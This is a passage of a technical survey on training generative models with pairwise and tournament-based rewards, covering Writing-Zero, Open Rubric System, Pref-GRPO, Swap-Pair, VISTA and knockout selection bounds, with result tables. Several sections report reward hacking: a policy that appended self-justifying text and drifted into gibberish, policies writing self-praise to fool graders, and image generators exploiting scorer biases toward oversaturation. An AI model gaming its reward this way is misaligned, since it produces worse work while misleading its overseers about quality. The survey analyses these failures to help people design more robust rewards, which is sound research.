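| 1 | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 3 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 6 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 9 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 12 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
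| 8 | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 24 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the right number of repeats depends on the format and the stage of training. Early on, they argue, drafts differ a lot and sharp eliminations work well, while later the drafts are closer and keeping several winners gives a softer signal. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for why three repeats with pairs gave the best score after 600 steps and the worst after 1,100. Variation between training runs is a simpler explanation. In the longest runs with pairs, scores late in the third pass through the data rose with the number of repeats, from 51.9 with one to 54.5 with four and 55.3 with eight, which is roughly what less noise in the reward should produce.

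Training time also depends little on the number of calls. Four repeats with pairs took 73 hours and the round robin took 89, although both use 28 calls per group. One repeat took 60 hours with 7 calls, and tripling the calls to 21 added only 8 hours.

### Checks with a different judge and a different benchmark

The 72-billion-parameter judge provided the training rewards and also graded the final reports, so a policy could score well by learning that judge's biases. To check for this, Yang and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grade the policies saved after 600 steps. The tournament policies scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the round robin and 33.5 for GDPO, so their lead doesn't come only from fitting the original judge's biases.

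However, the two judges ranked the settings differently. The policy trained with fours and three repeats scored below the round-robin policy under the training judge (42.6 against 46.3) but above it under the new judge (38.7 against 35.5). The check also came before GDPO had caught up, so it doesn't show whether the 4.38-point lead at 1,100 steps would hold under the new judge.

The lead was much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark. The best policy trained on individual scores reached 50.6, the round robin 51.7, and the four tournaments between 51.1 and 52.5. Only one tournament beat the round robin.

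### Comparing each output with a random member of its group

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model for creative writing in Chinese, using a judge that writes its own criteria for each pair of texts. The judge starts from general writing principles, adds principles that suit the prompt and the two texts, writes a critique, and then scores each text from 0 to 10. To build the judge, the researchers first trained Qwen3-32B-Base on about 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all for pairs where Claude had agreed with the human preference whichever text came first. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the judge for agreeing with human preferences.

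During policy training, the program picks a random output from each group as the anchor and compares the others with it. An output that beats the anchor gets an advantage of +1, and one that ties or loses gets −1. The program doesn't subtract a mean or divide by a standard deviation.

An output's advantage, averaged over all possible anchors, is twice its round-robin win rate minus 1, which is the reward Swamy and colleagues use in their theory. A single anchor gives a much noisier version of that reward. If the anchor is very good or very bad, nearly all the outputs get the same advantage, so the program discards such groups. With the paper's threshold, it keeps a group of sixteen only if between 4 and 12 outputs beat the anchor.

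The comparison policy is Qwen3-32B-Base trained with GRPO on scores from a conventional scorer. The in-house test has 211 user requests, and a separate scorer fitted to human preferences grades the responses.

| Model | In-house test | WritingBench | Mean length | Mean length of self-justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 1.23 | 6.89 | – | – |
| Trained on individual scores | 2.83 | 8.87 | 1,872 | 417 |
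| Trained on comparisons | 3.84 | 8.29 | 1,292 | 58 |

The policy trained on individual scores learned to append long passages explaining how well its text met the request, and some of its outputs became gibberish. It still got the higher score on WritingBench, a public benchmark, but Jia and colleagues think reward hacking inflated that score.

The pairwise judge won even though it was less accurate than the scorer. On creative writing, it agreed with human preferences on 57.5% of pairs, against 64.7% for the scorer, which was trained on far more data. The judge may have been more accurate during training than on the test pairs, which may have been much closer in quality than the outputs of an untrained base model. Training also pushes a policy toward whatever the judge overrates, so the kind of mistakes a judge makes can matter more than their number.

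We can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from comparing texts, because the two training runs also used different training algorithms, and one judge wrote critiques while the other only produced a number. The gap was smaller in a second pair of runs, which started from a model already trained to write. Human evaluators preferred the comparison-trained policy's text in 28 cases and the score-trained policy's in 18, a split that chance could easily produce, and called the other 120 equal.

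### Criteria written for each pair

Much the same team at Alibaba developed the idea further in February 2026. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, use an ordinary language model as the judge, with no special training. They put all the guidance into a text they call a meta-rubric, which tells the judge how to write criteria for a given pair. The judge works through five steps:

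1. It analyses the user's request.
2. It lists hard limits for this request concerning safety, instructions and facts. If the user has asked for fewer than 100 words, for example, that is a limit.
3. It finds one to five decisive differences between the two answers and labels each as a veto, core, important or a highlight.
4. It turns these into criteria.
5. It compares the answers on each criterion, with a score from −2 to +2.

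A program then combines the scores. If vₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ its weight, the result of the match is

s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose answer A has a slightly clearer argument (+1, with weight 3) and a much worse tone (−2, with weight 1). Then s = (3 − 2) / 4 = +0.25, and A wins narrowly. If one answer breaks a hard limit and the other doesn't, the judge must give that criterion a score of 100 in favour of the compliant answer, which outweighs all the other criteria.

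The veto compares two answers, so it has no effect when both break the same limit. For limits that a program can check, such as length or format, the system also adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each answer, regardless of its opponent.

To see which steps matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured how often the judge agreed with the benchmarks' labels. RewardBench 2 covers factual accuracy, instruction following, mathematics and safety, among other areas. The labels in the Chinese part of PPE Preference come from users' votes on chatbot answers.

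| Version | RewardBench 2 (%) | PPE Preference, Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Without listing the differences first | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Answers scored one at a time | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Original meta-rubric, before refinement | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Writing the criteria before seeing the answers lowered scores by 4.5 points on one benchmark and 6.8 on the other, about as much as removing comparison altogether. So comparing answers helped mainly because it let the judge choose relevant criteria. The wording of the meta-rubric mattered just as much. Jia and colleagues refined it with a search in which a smaller model proposed edits, and each edited version was used to judge about 2,000 human-labeled pairs.

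When criteria are written after reading both answers, the judge may form a preference first and then choose criteria that justify it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces this risk but does not remove it. *EnGRICH* uses a separate model call to write the criteria, which at least puts the criteria and the final verdict in separate messages. Sun and colleagues avoid the risk by fixing the criteria before the judge sees the answers, but they need a large set of human preferences to build their bank of criteria.

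### Training with criteria for each pair

Jia and colleagues also trained a 235-billion-parameter policy on these rewards, again comparing each output with a random member of its group. Two other runs used the same starting model and data. One used rewards from a conventional scorer, and the other used rewards from the same judge and meta-rubric applied to one answer at a time.

| Benchmark | Conventional scorer | Rubric, one answer at a time | Rubric, comparisons |
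|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The last two columns give one of the cleaner tests of pairwise comparison against scoring, because both use the same judge and principles. Pairwise comparison gained 1.9 points on average. More than half of that comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades creative writing. IFEval and IFScale test instruction following and SimpleQA tests factual recall, so the table is weak evidence of whether the policy writes better. Each method also had only one training run.

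The judge compares each pair in both orders and calls the pair "same" if the verdicts conflict. The share of such pairs rose from about 30% at the start of training to 45% by step 70 and stayed there. With the same judge, the share on the benchmarks was between 6 and 21%. Outputs from one policy are much more alike than the pairs in a typical benchmark, so a judge's benchmark accuracy overstates how often it will give a usable verdict in training. Calling these pairs "same" is better than rewarding the policy at random, but from step 70 on, nearly half the comparisons produced no winner.

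Judging also took a lot of compute and time. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of each training step's time, compared with 33% for generating the outputs. The full 149-step run took about five days.

### Using comparisons to find new criteria

A rubric that works at the start of training can stop working once the policy has learned to satisfy it. Other work found that policies trained on rubrics learn to produce responses that praise themselves, with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which fool the grader. A rubric writer is unlikely to include a criterion against this before seeing it happen.

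In October 2025, Rezaei and colleagues proposed using comparisons to update the rubric while still rewarding outputs one at a time. At each training step, their method pairs eight outputs from the current policy with eight from a control model, which is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair, lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria for the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini then scores each output against the extended rubric, and the weighted scores go into GRPO as usual.

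A mathematical bound explains why filling in missing criteria should help. Suppose the true quality of an output is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. The difference between the ideal update and the actual one is then at most

√(E‖∇ log π‖²) · Σ |wₘ|

where π is the probability the policy gives to an output, and the sum runs over the weights of the missing criteria. Each correct addition lowers the bound. But it assumes that the added criteria really are part of quality and have the right weights, which o3-mini can't guarantee.

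Training used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and started from human-written rubrics. The last column shows the average score on unseen prompts under human-written rubrics, and the other columns show win rates on public benchmarks.

| Criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Human rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 61.0 |
| Plus a fixed general list | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 59.4 |
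| Plus criteria found in single outputs | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 62.9 |
| Plus criteria from pairs with the initial model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| Plus criteria from pairs with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 63.2 |

The main result is a rise from 46.4 to 55.0 on AlpacaEval. Adjusting for length reduces that gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so much of it probably comes from longer answers. On the human rubrics, comparing outputs scored 63.2, little better than the 62.9 for reading single outputs. The advantage of more than 5 points on Arena-Hard is more convincing.

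The new criteria often ask for evidence or practical advice. Some target attempts to game the grader, such as "over-specification and over-enumeration". *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. A model reads reports of failed and successful runs and proposes behaviours that separate them. It also rewrites or ignores existing criteria that apply to nearly every run. In GRPO, a criterion that every output meets cancels out, but the judge still has to check it.

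This approach needs only eight comparisons per prompt, far fewer than a round robin. However, a difference between responses still has no effect on the reward if neither the original rubric nor o3-mini detects it.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Some developers use the policy itself to compare outputs. The Chinese company Moonshot describes such a system on its Kimi site for Kimi K2, a large open model from July 2025. A program checks answers to tasks such as mathematics and competition coding, while the model acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing a research report.

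In the procedure Nain summarises in *Kimi K2*, the developers first trained the critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt several times, and the critic ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs. The critic uses core rubrics for general values, prescriptive rubrics for specific rules, and rubrics written by human annotators. It can decide how to weight them.

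According to centron's *Kimi K2 Post-Training*, a vendor's tutorial, the core values include clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, while the specific rules forbid both opening with praise and justifying the answer. The second rule targets a behavior that *Writing-Zero* measured, in which a policy trained on individual scores devoted more than a fifth of its text to explaining how good the rest was. A written rule can directly address a known trick, but it doesn't help with tricks nobody has noticed yet.

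A critic that shares the policy's weights can miss the same errors the policy misses. Moonshot keeps updating the critic during training with results from tasks that a program can check, which should stop its judgments on those tasks from becoming less accurate. The updates would also make it a better judge of essays only to the extent that skill at judging mathematics and code carries over to writing.

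## Comparisons in image and video generation

An image generator doesn't write tokens, so GRPO needs other probabilities to change. Many current generators use flow matching. In pretraining, a program mixes an image x₀ with random noise x₁,

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

and a network learns the direction from image to noise, x₁ − x₀, for every mixture. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the learned direction backwards in small steps until t = 0.

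The usual sampler is deterministic once the starting noise is chosen, so no step has a probability that training could raise or lower. Flow-GRPO, the training method that Pref-GRPO builds on, adds fresh noise at every step and adjusts the step's direction to keep the overall distribution of images the same. Each step then becomes a draw from a normal distribution, so the program can calculate its probability. The judge sees only the finished image, and every step gets that image's advantage, just as every token of a text gets the text's advantage.

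### Drift under learned scorers

In Pref-GRPO (August 2025), Wang and colleagues sampled eight images per prompt from the same starting noise, so the images differed only because of the noise in later steps. Scorers gave such similar images nearly equal scores, which leads to the "illusory advantage" described earlier. The policy can then easily exploit colour and brightness. If a scorer slightly overrates vivid images, the policy can raise its scores on every prompt by making everything more vivid, without getting better at drawing what the user asked for.

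With rewards from the preference scorer HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160. This failure was more sudden than the drift toward darker images under UnifiedReward. Adding a score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, reduced the drift under HPSv2 but didn't remove it.

Pref-GRPO uses win rates from a judge that compares every pair of images in the group. Its images kept the original style of the generator, FLUX.1-dev. The table supplements the benchmark totals given earlier. Text and logic are two of UniGenBench's ten categories, and T2I-CompBench is another test of how well images follow prompts. ImageReward and the aesthetic score are learned measures of quality that none of the training runs used.

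| Reward | Text | Logic | T2I-CompBench | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 32.2 | 30.9 | 48.2 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 31.3 | 28.2 | 46.8 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 33.1 | 31.0 | 49.2 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 34.4 | 32.1 | 50.2 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Pref-GRPO | 47.1 | 44.1 | 51.9 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The generator in the HPSv2 row followed prompts less well after training and produced oversaturated images, yet both quality scores in the last two columns went up. Pref-GRPO's lead on those scores is therefore weak evidence that its images didn't drift. The prompt-following results are more convincing, although a model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, also grades UniGenBench. It agreed with the majority of five people on 83% of 400 checks.

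The gains are also uneven. Pref-GRPO beat UnifiedReward by about 12 points on text and on logic but by less than one point on grammar. Its judge model generates reasoning before choosing, which may help most with images that contain writing or depict cause and effect. If so, part of the gain comes from a better judge, as the earlier test with score-derived win rates also suggested.

To test the effect of a less reliable judge, Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the match results at random. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. The small drop is not very surprising. If a fraction p of results flips at random, an expected win rate of w becomes (1 − 2p)w + p, which preserves the order of the images, and GRPO restores the spread when it divides by the standard deviation. The test doesn't cover consistent biases, such as a preference for dark images.

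The extra judging took little time. On four GPUs that ran only the judge, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for individual scores. With sixteen images per group, the times were 22 and 5 seconds.

### One judge, asked in seven ways

Pref-GRPO changed both the judge and the method. In November 2026, Chang and colleagues isolated the effect of the method by keeping the same judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and changing only how they queried it. They trained SD3.5-Medium, an open image generator, on eight prompts per step with eight images each. To test it, they generated images from the same noise with the trained and untrained generators and scored both with HPSv2.1. The win rate is the share of 1,200 prompts on which the trained generator's image scored higher, so 50% would mean no improvement.

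| How the judge rewards a group | Messages per group | Win rate after 200 steps (%) | After 600 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listwise message | 1 | 55.0 | 58.6 |
| Each image rated alone | 8 | 56.2 | – |
| Repeated knockouts, as in Tournament-GRPO | 21 | 60.4 | – |
| Listwise, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Every pair in one order | 28 | 62.6 | 68.1 |
| Every pair in both orders, votes | 56 | 63.2 | 69.9 |
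| Swap-Pair | 56 | 66.4 | 74.3 |

This is some of the best evidence that comparing outputs gives better rewards than scoring them individually. With the same judge, comparing each pair of images in a single order beat individual ratings by 6.4 points, even though the judge favoured whichever image came first. But averaged listwise judging did almost as well with 8 messages instead of 28. The judge seems to benefit from seeing competing images together, whether in pairs or in longer lists.

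Asking about each pair again in reverse order added only 0.6 points when the program counted votes. Summing the log-odds from the same messages added another 3.2. A pipeline that already asks in both orders can make that change with almost no extra computation if it has access to the judge's probabilities.

The experiment also shows how unreliable a single training run can be. Chang and colleagues trained with each of these rewards using 16 random seeds, and the win rates of individual runs had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points. With only one run each of Swap-Pair and single-order pairs, the worse method would have come out ahead about 30% of the time. Chang and colleagues needed 24 seeds to estimate the difference between the two at 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 6.4. Larger training runs may vary less, but most of the text experiments described above had one run per method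 and differences of a similar size.

### What people and other metrics preferred

Five raters compared images for 300 new prompts, giving 1,500 judgements per pairing. They preferred the Swap-Pair generator's image to the untrained generator's 62.0% of the time. Its win rate was 58.6% against the generator trained on single listwise messages, 54.6% against the one trained on pairs in one order, and 53.1% against the one trained on two-order votes. The last figure is too close to 50% to rule out chance. The raters didn't compare Swap-Pair with the generator trained on Qwen's individual ratings, which is the comparison that matters most for the argument.

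Generators trained on a dedicated scorer still do best on the metric they were trained to optimise. A generator trained on HPSv2.1 won 83.6% of prompts by that measure, compared with 66.4% for Swap-Pair. One trained on PickScore, another learned scorer, won 79.3% by PickScore, compared with 57.8% for Swap-Pair. But people preferred Swap-Pair's images to those of both generators, with win rates of 58.1% and 56.5% respectively. Swap-Pair also led by small margins on three measures that no reward had optimised. Its GenEval score was 69.1, compared with 67.3 for the HPSv2.1 generator, 67.5 for the PickScore generator and 67.0 without training.

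The ranking held on a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, where Swap-Pair had an HPSv2.1 win rate of 62.7%, against 57.6% for pairs in one order and 53.4% for single listwise messages. It also held in a much larger setup with 1,152 images per step, where Swap-Pair reached 79.1% and Pref-GRPO's released reward reached 73.9%.

Replacing the UnifiedReward judge from Pref-GRPO with Qwen3-VL-8B improved results more than changing how the program queried the judge. With UnifiedReward, Swap-Pair reached only 60.7% on SD3.5-Medium, 2.2 points above the released reward.

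Swap-Pair nearly doubled the length of a training step on one GPU, from 43.6 seconds with a single listwise message to 81.2 seconds. Generating the images and updating the policy took 41.8 seconds in both cases, so judging took 39.4 seconds with Swap-Pair and 1.8 with the listwise message. Single listwise messages still did worse when given more compute, reaching 58.6% after 600 steps and 7.3 GPU-hours, while Swap-Pair's 200 steps took 4.5 GPU-hours. Averaged listwise judging and one-order pairs also did worse than Swap-Pair with the same number of GPU-hours.

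The longer runs showed no obvious drift. Colour saturation stayed within 1.4% of the untrained generator's, although image variety fell by about 6%.

### Diffusion models in a game against themselves

Scoring a policy's outputs by their win rates within a group already makes the policy compete with itself. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) derives a training rule directly from that game for diffusion models, which also turn noise into an image step by step. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, the image counterpart of the minimax winner, with a penalty for moving away from the original generator, as in *RSPO*.

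If pₛ is the policy after s rounds and p_ref the original generator, the ideal next policy is

pₛ₊₁(x) ∝ exp(P(x beats pₛ) / η) · p_ref(x)^γ · pₛ(x)^(1 − γ)

where P(x beats pₛ) is the probability that people prefer x to an image from the current policy, and η sets how cautious the step is. The number γ sets the anchor. At γ = 1, each round starts again from the original generator, which is close to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. At γ = 0, each round builds only on the last policy, and the images can drift.

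Nobody can compute this formula exactly for an image model, because that would require the win rate of every possible image. Hu and colleagues instead generate eight images per prompt, pick the best and the worst, and train the policy to raise the probability of the best relative to the worst. Setting γ = ½ worked best overall. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it gave an average ImageReward of 0.89, compared with 0.69 at γ = 1.

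The table shows results for SDXL, a larger image generator. The win rates against the untrained generator are averages over five scorers.

| Test prompts | DPO on new samples (%) | Equilibrium training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 74.2 | 77.7 |
| PartiPrompts | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| HPSv2 | 75.2 | 77.3 |

The main argument for this approach is that it can handle cyclic preferences, but the experiment doesn't test that. To choose the best and worst image, a program ranks the eight images by each of five scorers and averages the ranks. An average rank is a single number, so the preferences inside a group can't form a cycle. The same five scorers also produce the win rates in the table, so the policy was evaluated on the measures it was trained on. Even so, its CLIP win rate against the untrained SDXL on PartiPrompts was only 45.8%. The results are better evidence for anchoring to both policies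 than for the game theory.

### Why video is harder to compare

Video lengthens the judge's input for every match. In *VISTA* (Do, Wan and colleagues, 2025), each video takes up more than 2,000 tokens of that input. At 2,000 tokens each, rating eight clips separately takes 16,000 tokens of video, while showing every pair in both orders takes 224,000. Generating a clip also takes far more compute than generating an image, which limits how many clips a group can contain.

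A judge of video also has more to check. Whether a ball bounces believably depends on many frames in sequence, and a hand may have six fingers for only a moment. Sound can be clear but out of sync with the picture. In *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) had experts compare clips using 15 criteria in three groups: colour and light, physical consistency and sharpness, and camera work. General-purpose judges struggle with the basics of such a rubric. InternVL 3.5, an advanced vision-language model, correctly identified the type of shot composition only about 20% of the time.

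After special training, the same model picked the clip that experts preferred in 69% of pairs, up from 60%. When the order of the clips was swapped, it reversed 16% of its verdicts, while a version that wrote out its reasoning reversed 21% and UniRM, a general-purpose judge, reversed 30%. On another benchmark, with clips of about two seconds, all three reversed between 10% and 11%.

Clear winners can be rare on a single criterion. In 78% of the training pairs, the experts saw no difference in camera work, and the judge learned to answer "no difference" even when it had correctly described a difference. Han and colleagues reduced this tendency by giving the judge partial credit for naming a winner when there was one, even if it named the wrong one. A policy trained with the uncorrected judge would have received almost no signal about camera work.

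If one clip has better movement and the other better sound, the verdict depends on how the judge weighs them. Deciding matches by the number of criteria won can also produce cycles, as it did with the report drafts. The verdict also covers the whole clip, and *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, points out that rewards usually apply to a clip while training changes many generation steps, so it is hard to tell which steps caused a fault. It says reinforcement learning with PPO is still fairly uncommon for video because stable and detailed rewards are difficult to design.

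### Choosing videos and rewriting prompts

*VISTA*, from October 2025, leaves the video generator unchanged and improves its prompts. Do and colleagues used Google's Veo 3 to generate the videos and Gemini 2.5 Flash for everything else:

1. Gemini turns the user's request into several detailed prompts, divided into timed scenes with characters, dialogue, camera work and sound. The original request stays in the pool.
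2. Veo generates up to 30 videos.
3. Gemini writes a critique of each video, then compares them two at a time in both orders. Winners advance until one video is left.
4. For picture, sound and context, one judge reviews the winning video, a second looks for flaws, and a third combines their reports.
5. Gemini works out whether each fault comes from the prompt or from the limits of the generator, and rewrites the prompt. New videos then compete with the current winner.

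Each match compares two videos on five criteria: visual fidelity, physical common sense, fit with the prompt, fit between sound and picture, and engagement. A video gets 1 for each criterion it wins and ½ for each tie, minus a penalty λ for each criterion it violates, and the program divides the total by five. With λ = 1, a video that wins three criteria but violates two scores 0.2 and loses to a rival that wins the other two with no violations and scores 0.4. If both videos violate the same criteria, the penalties cancel.

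After five rounds, an automatic judge preferred *VISTA*'s videos to those from the plain prompt in 45.9% of single-scene cases, and the reverse in 13.9%. For videos with several scenes, the figures were 46.3% and 11.2%. Gemini both chose and graded the videos, so the human evaluation matters more. On 50 prompts, five people preferred *VISTA*'s video to the strongest competing method's in 66.4% of comparisons.

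It is unclear how much of *VISTA*'s lead comes from its tournament. For single scenes, the competing method also rewrote prompts, generated as many videos and picked the best by knockout, judging each pair in both orders, so using a tournament can't explain the lead. In a separate test on half the prompts, Do and colleagues replaced *VISTA*'s selection step with that simpler knockout. The win rate over plain prompts after five rounds fell to about 33% for both single-scene and multi-scene videos, though the simpler version was ahead in the third round on multi-scene videos, by 44.2% to 38.4%. The test suggests that critiques and separate criteria help the judge choose, but it doesn't compare a tournament with scoring each video individually.

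A light version that made one video per round, with no selection, still improved steadily on multi-scene prompts. It is an attractive option because the full system used about 28 videos and 700,000 tokens per round, mostly for the tournament. Over five rounds, the full system therefore uses around 140 videos and 3.5 million tokens to deliver one video.

*Maestro* (2025) is a counterpart for still images, in which several cooperating agents help a text-to-image system improve its own results.

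### Training video generators on win rates

Very little work trains a video generator on comparisons within a group. Two papers from 2026 do, and both use Pref-GRPO to train versions of the open generator Wan.

Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, trained the generators Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 with a judge that adapts its criteria to each pair. The judge always covers three general areas and adds others to suit the content, such as the dynamics and physics of the action in a scene with a lot of physical contact. It picks a winner in each area and then an overall winner. The researchers report consistent improvements in both generators.

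Han and colleagues also trained Wan2.2 with Pref-GRPO and report that the results support their main findings, but their main experiment used a form of weighted imitation. The generator learned to imitate high-quality reference videos, and a reference got more weight the more clearly it beat the generator's own attempt. Experts saw a noticeable improvement in about 45% of the results. Most of the gain on outside measures came from imitation rather than the weighting. UniRM's average score rose from 2.817 to 2.892 with unweighted imitation and to 2.911 with the best weights.

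Individual scores are still common in video training. *TeleBoost* (2026) and *TAGRPO* (2026), which generates video from a still image, both use GRPO with one score per video. GRPO standardises the scores within each group but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so *TeleBoost* is only partly right when it argues that this step already turns scoring into a ranking problem. *RewardVerse* (2026) tries to improve the scorer with rubrics, tests it against human ratings on 16 aspects of video quality, and then uses it as a reward.

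Simple scores can work well as rewards for video generation. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), the HuDA method rewarded videos only for how confidently a detector recognised people in them and how well they followed the prompt over time. Human evaluators preferred its videos to those of the original Wan 2.1 in 73% of cases. A tournament for video would have to beat a reward like this by enough to justify the extra judging. A comparison like Chang and colleagues', which tested different ways to ask the same judge, could settle whether it does, but theirs covers only images. They name video as a next target.

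## Choosing one output from many by tournament

Selecting one report is easier than rewarding every draft because the order of the rejected drafts doesn't matter, so a knockout tournament, like the one *VISTA* runs among video clips, can be enough. Unlucky pairings matter less when a group contains several good outputs, because if one is knocked out, the judge may still pick another.

### How reliable a knockout can be

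Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analyse a two-stage method. First, a language model independently writes N candidate solutions to a problem. Then a program runs a knockout tournament with a random draw. A judge, which can be the same model, compares the two candidates in each match K times. The candidate that wins more than half of the comparisons advances, and a coin toss decides ties.

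The guarantee depends on two probabilities. The chance that a candidate is correct, p_gen, must be above zero. The chance that a single comparison favours a correct candidate over an incorrect one must be at least p_comp for every such pair, with p_comp above one half. Then

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · exp(−2K(p_comp − ½)²)

where ⌈log₂ N⌉ is the number of rounds.

The first term is an upper bound on the chance that every candidate is wrong. Each one is wrong with probability at most 1 − p_gen, and the candidates are independent, so these probabilities multiply.

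The second term limits the chance that the knockout eliminates every correct candidate. We can derive it by following one correct candidate through the bracket. If it meets another correct candidate, one of them advances whatever the judge decides, and we follow the winner. If it meets an incorrect candidate, its expected share of wins in the K comparisons is at least p_comp, so it can lose the match only if its actual share falls short of that by p_comp − ½ or more. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of independent results is to stray far from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−2K(p_comp − ½)²). Such a loss could happen in any of the ⌈log₂ N⌉ rounds, so we multiply the bound by ⌈log₂ N⌉.

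Suppose one candidate in five is correct, the judge is right 80% of the time, and the program runs a tournament of sixteen candidates with 25 comparisons per match. The first term is 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8%, and the second is 4 · e^(−4.5), or 4.4%, so the method fails at most 7.3% of the time. It uses 375 comparisons in total. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1%, Chen and colleagues' formulas give 27 candidates and 39 comparisons per match. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the number of comparisons per match rises to 346.

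The bound is very cautious. With nine comparisons per match instead of 25, it allows a failure rate of 82%, but the actual rate is about 4%. To calculate the actual rate, let p be the share of correct candidates in one round and c the chance that a correct candidate wins a match against an incorrect one. A winner is correct if both candidates were correct, or if one was and it won, so the share in the next round is

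p² + 2p(1 − p)c

With one comparison per match, c is 0.8, and the share rises from 20% to 30%, 42%, 57% and 71% over four rounds, reaching 96% after seven. So a knockout of 128 candidates with one comparison per match (127 comparisons) is about as reliable as a knockout of 16 with nine per match (135 comparisons). The smaller knockout is better when candidates take a lot of compute to generate, as research reports do.

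In mathematics, a common alternative to a tournament is to pick the most frequent answer. But if a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. This method also doesn't work for reports, since no two are the same.

### What "correct" can mean without an answer key

The condition on p_comp applies to every pair, so a judge that is right 80% of the time overall can still fail it. For example, the judge might always be right about four pairs in five and always wrong about the fifth. Repeating a comparison would then never help, because the judge would give the same answer each time.

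Chen and colleagues also propose a league, which compares each candidate with K random opponents and selects the one with the highest average win rate. A correct candidate can then lose to an incorrect one and still finish first. The league needs N · K comparisons for N candidates, and it still fails if an incorrect candidate wins unusually often.

They tested both methods on multiple-choice and mathematics questions, which have right answers. For a travel plan or a report, "correct" could mean that a careful reader would accept it. Then p_gen is the share of acceptable drafts. But p_comp must also cover comparisons between a draft just above the threshold and one just below it, where any judge is close to guessing. If p_comp is 0.51, the formula requires about 35,000 comparisons per match for a 1% failure rate with 27 candidates. This makes the guarantee useless for such close pairs, although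 mistakes between them matter least.

For tasks without automatic checks, the judge is better modeled as having a margin of error, g. It always picks the better of two drafts if their quality differs by more than g, and may pick either one otherwise. Each round of a knockout can then lower the quality of the best remaining draft by at most g, so the winner among eight drafts is at most 3g worse than the best, and the winner among sixteen at most 4g. In a round robin, the draft with the most wins is at most 2g worse than the best, however many drafts there are. A draft further behind would have fewer wins than the best one, because it would lose to the best one and could beat only drafts that the best one also beats. For eight drafts, a knockout's guarantee is only somewhat weaker, and it takes 7 matches instead of 28. Both guarantees assume that the judge's criteria for quality match the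 user's.

### A judge trained to compare

A better judge raises p_comp directly. *Reward Reasoning Model* (May 2025) trains a model to reason at length before naming the better of two responses. Training used reinforcement learning on about 420,000 pairs, with a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. The judge then ran a knockout tournament among 32 responses to each question from three datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level science. The table shows how often each selector picked a correct response.

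| Selector | MMLU-Pro (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, a conventional scorer | 67.0 | 56.3 | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64.8 | 56.9 | 46.3 | 56.0 |
| Trained judge, 7 billion parameters | 69.1 | 82.0 | 49.2 | 66.8 |
| Trained judge, 32 billion parameters | 81.3 | 89.8 | 61.1 | 77.4 |
| The same, with five votes per match | 83.0 | 91.8 | 64.3 | 79.7 |

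The larger judge's lead of more than 21 points over the scorer doesn't show that knockouts beat individual scores, because the two models were trained differently and only the judge reasons. Reasoning clearly helped, since on a separate test of reasoning problems the 32-billion-parameter judge chose the better response in 98.3% of pairs, compared with 90.9% for a version trained on the same data to answer immediately. There is no comparison with the same reasoning judge scoring responses one at a time.

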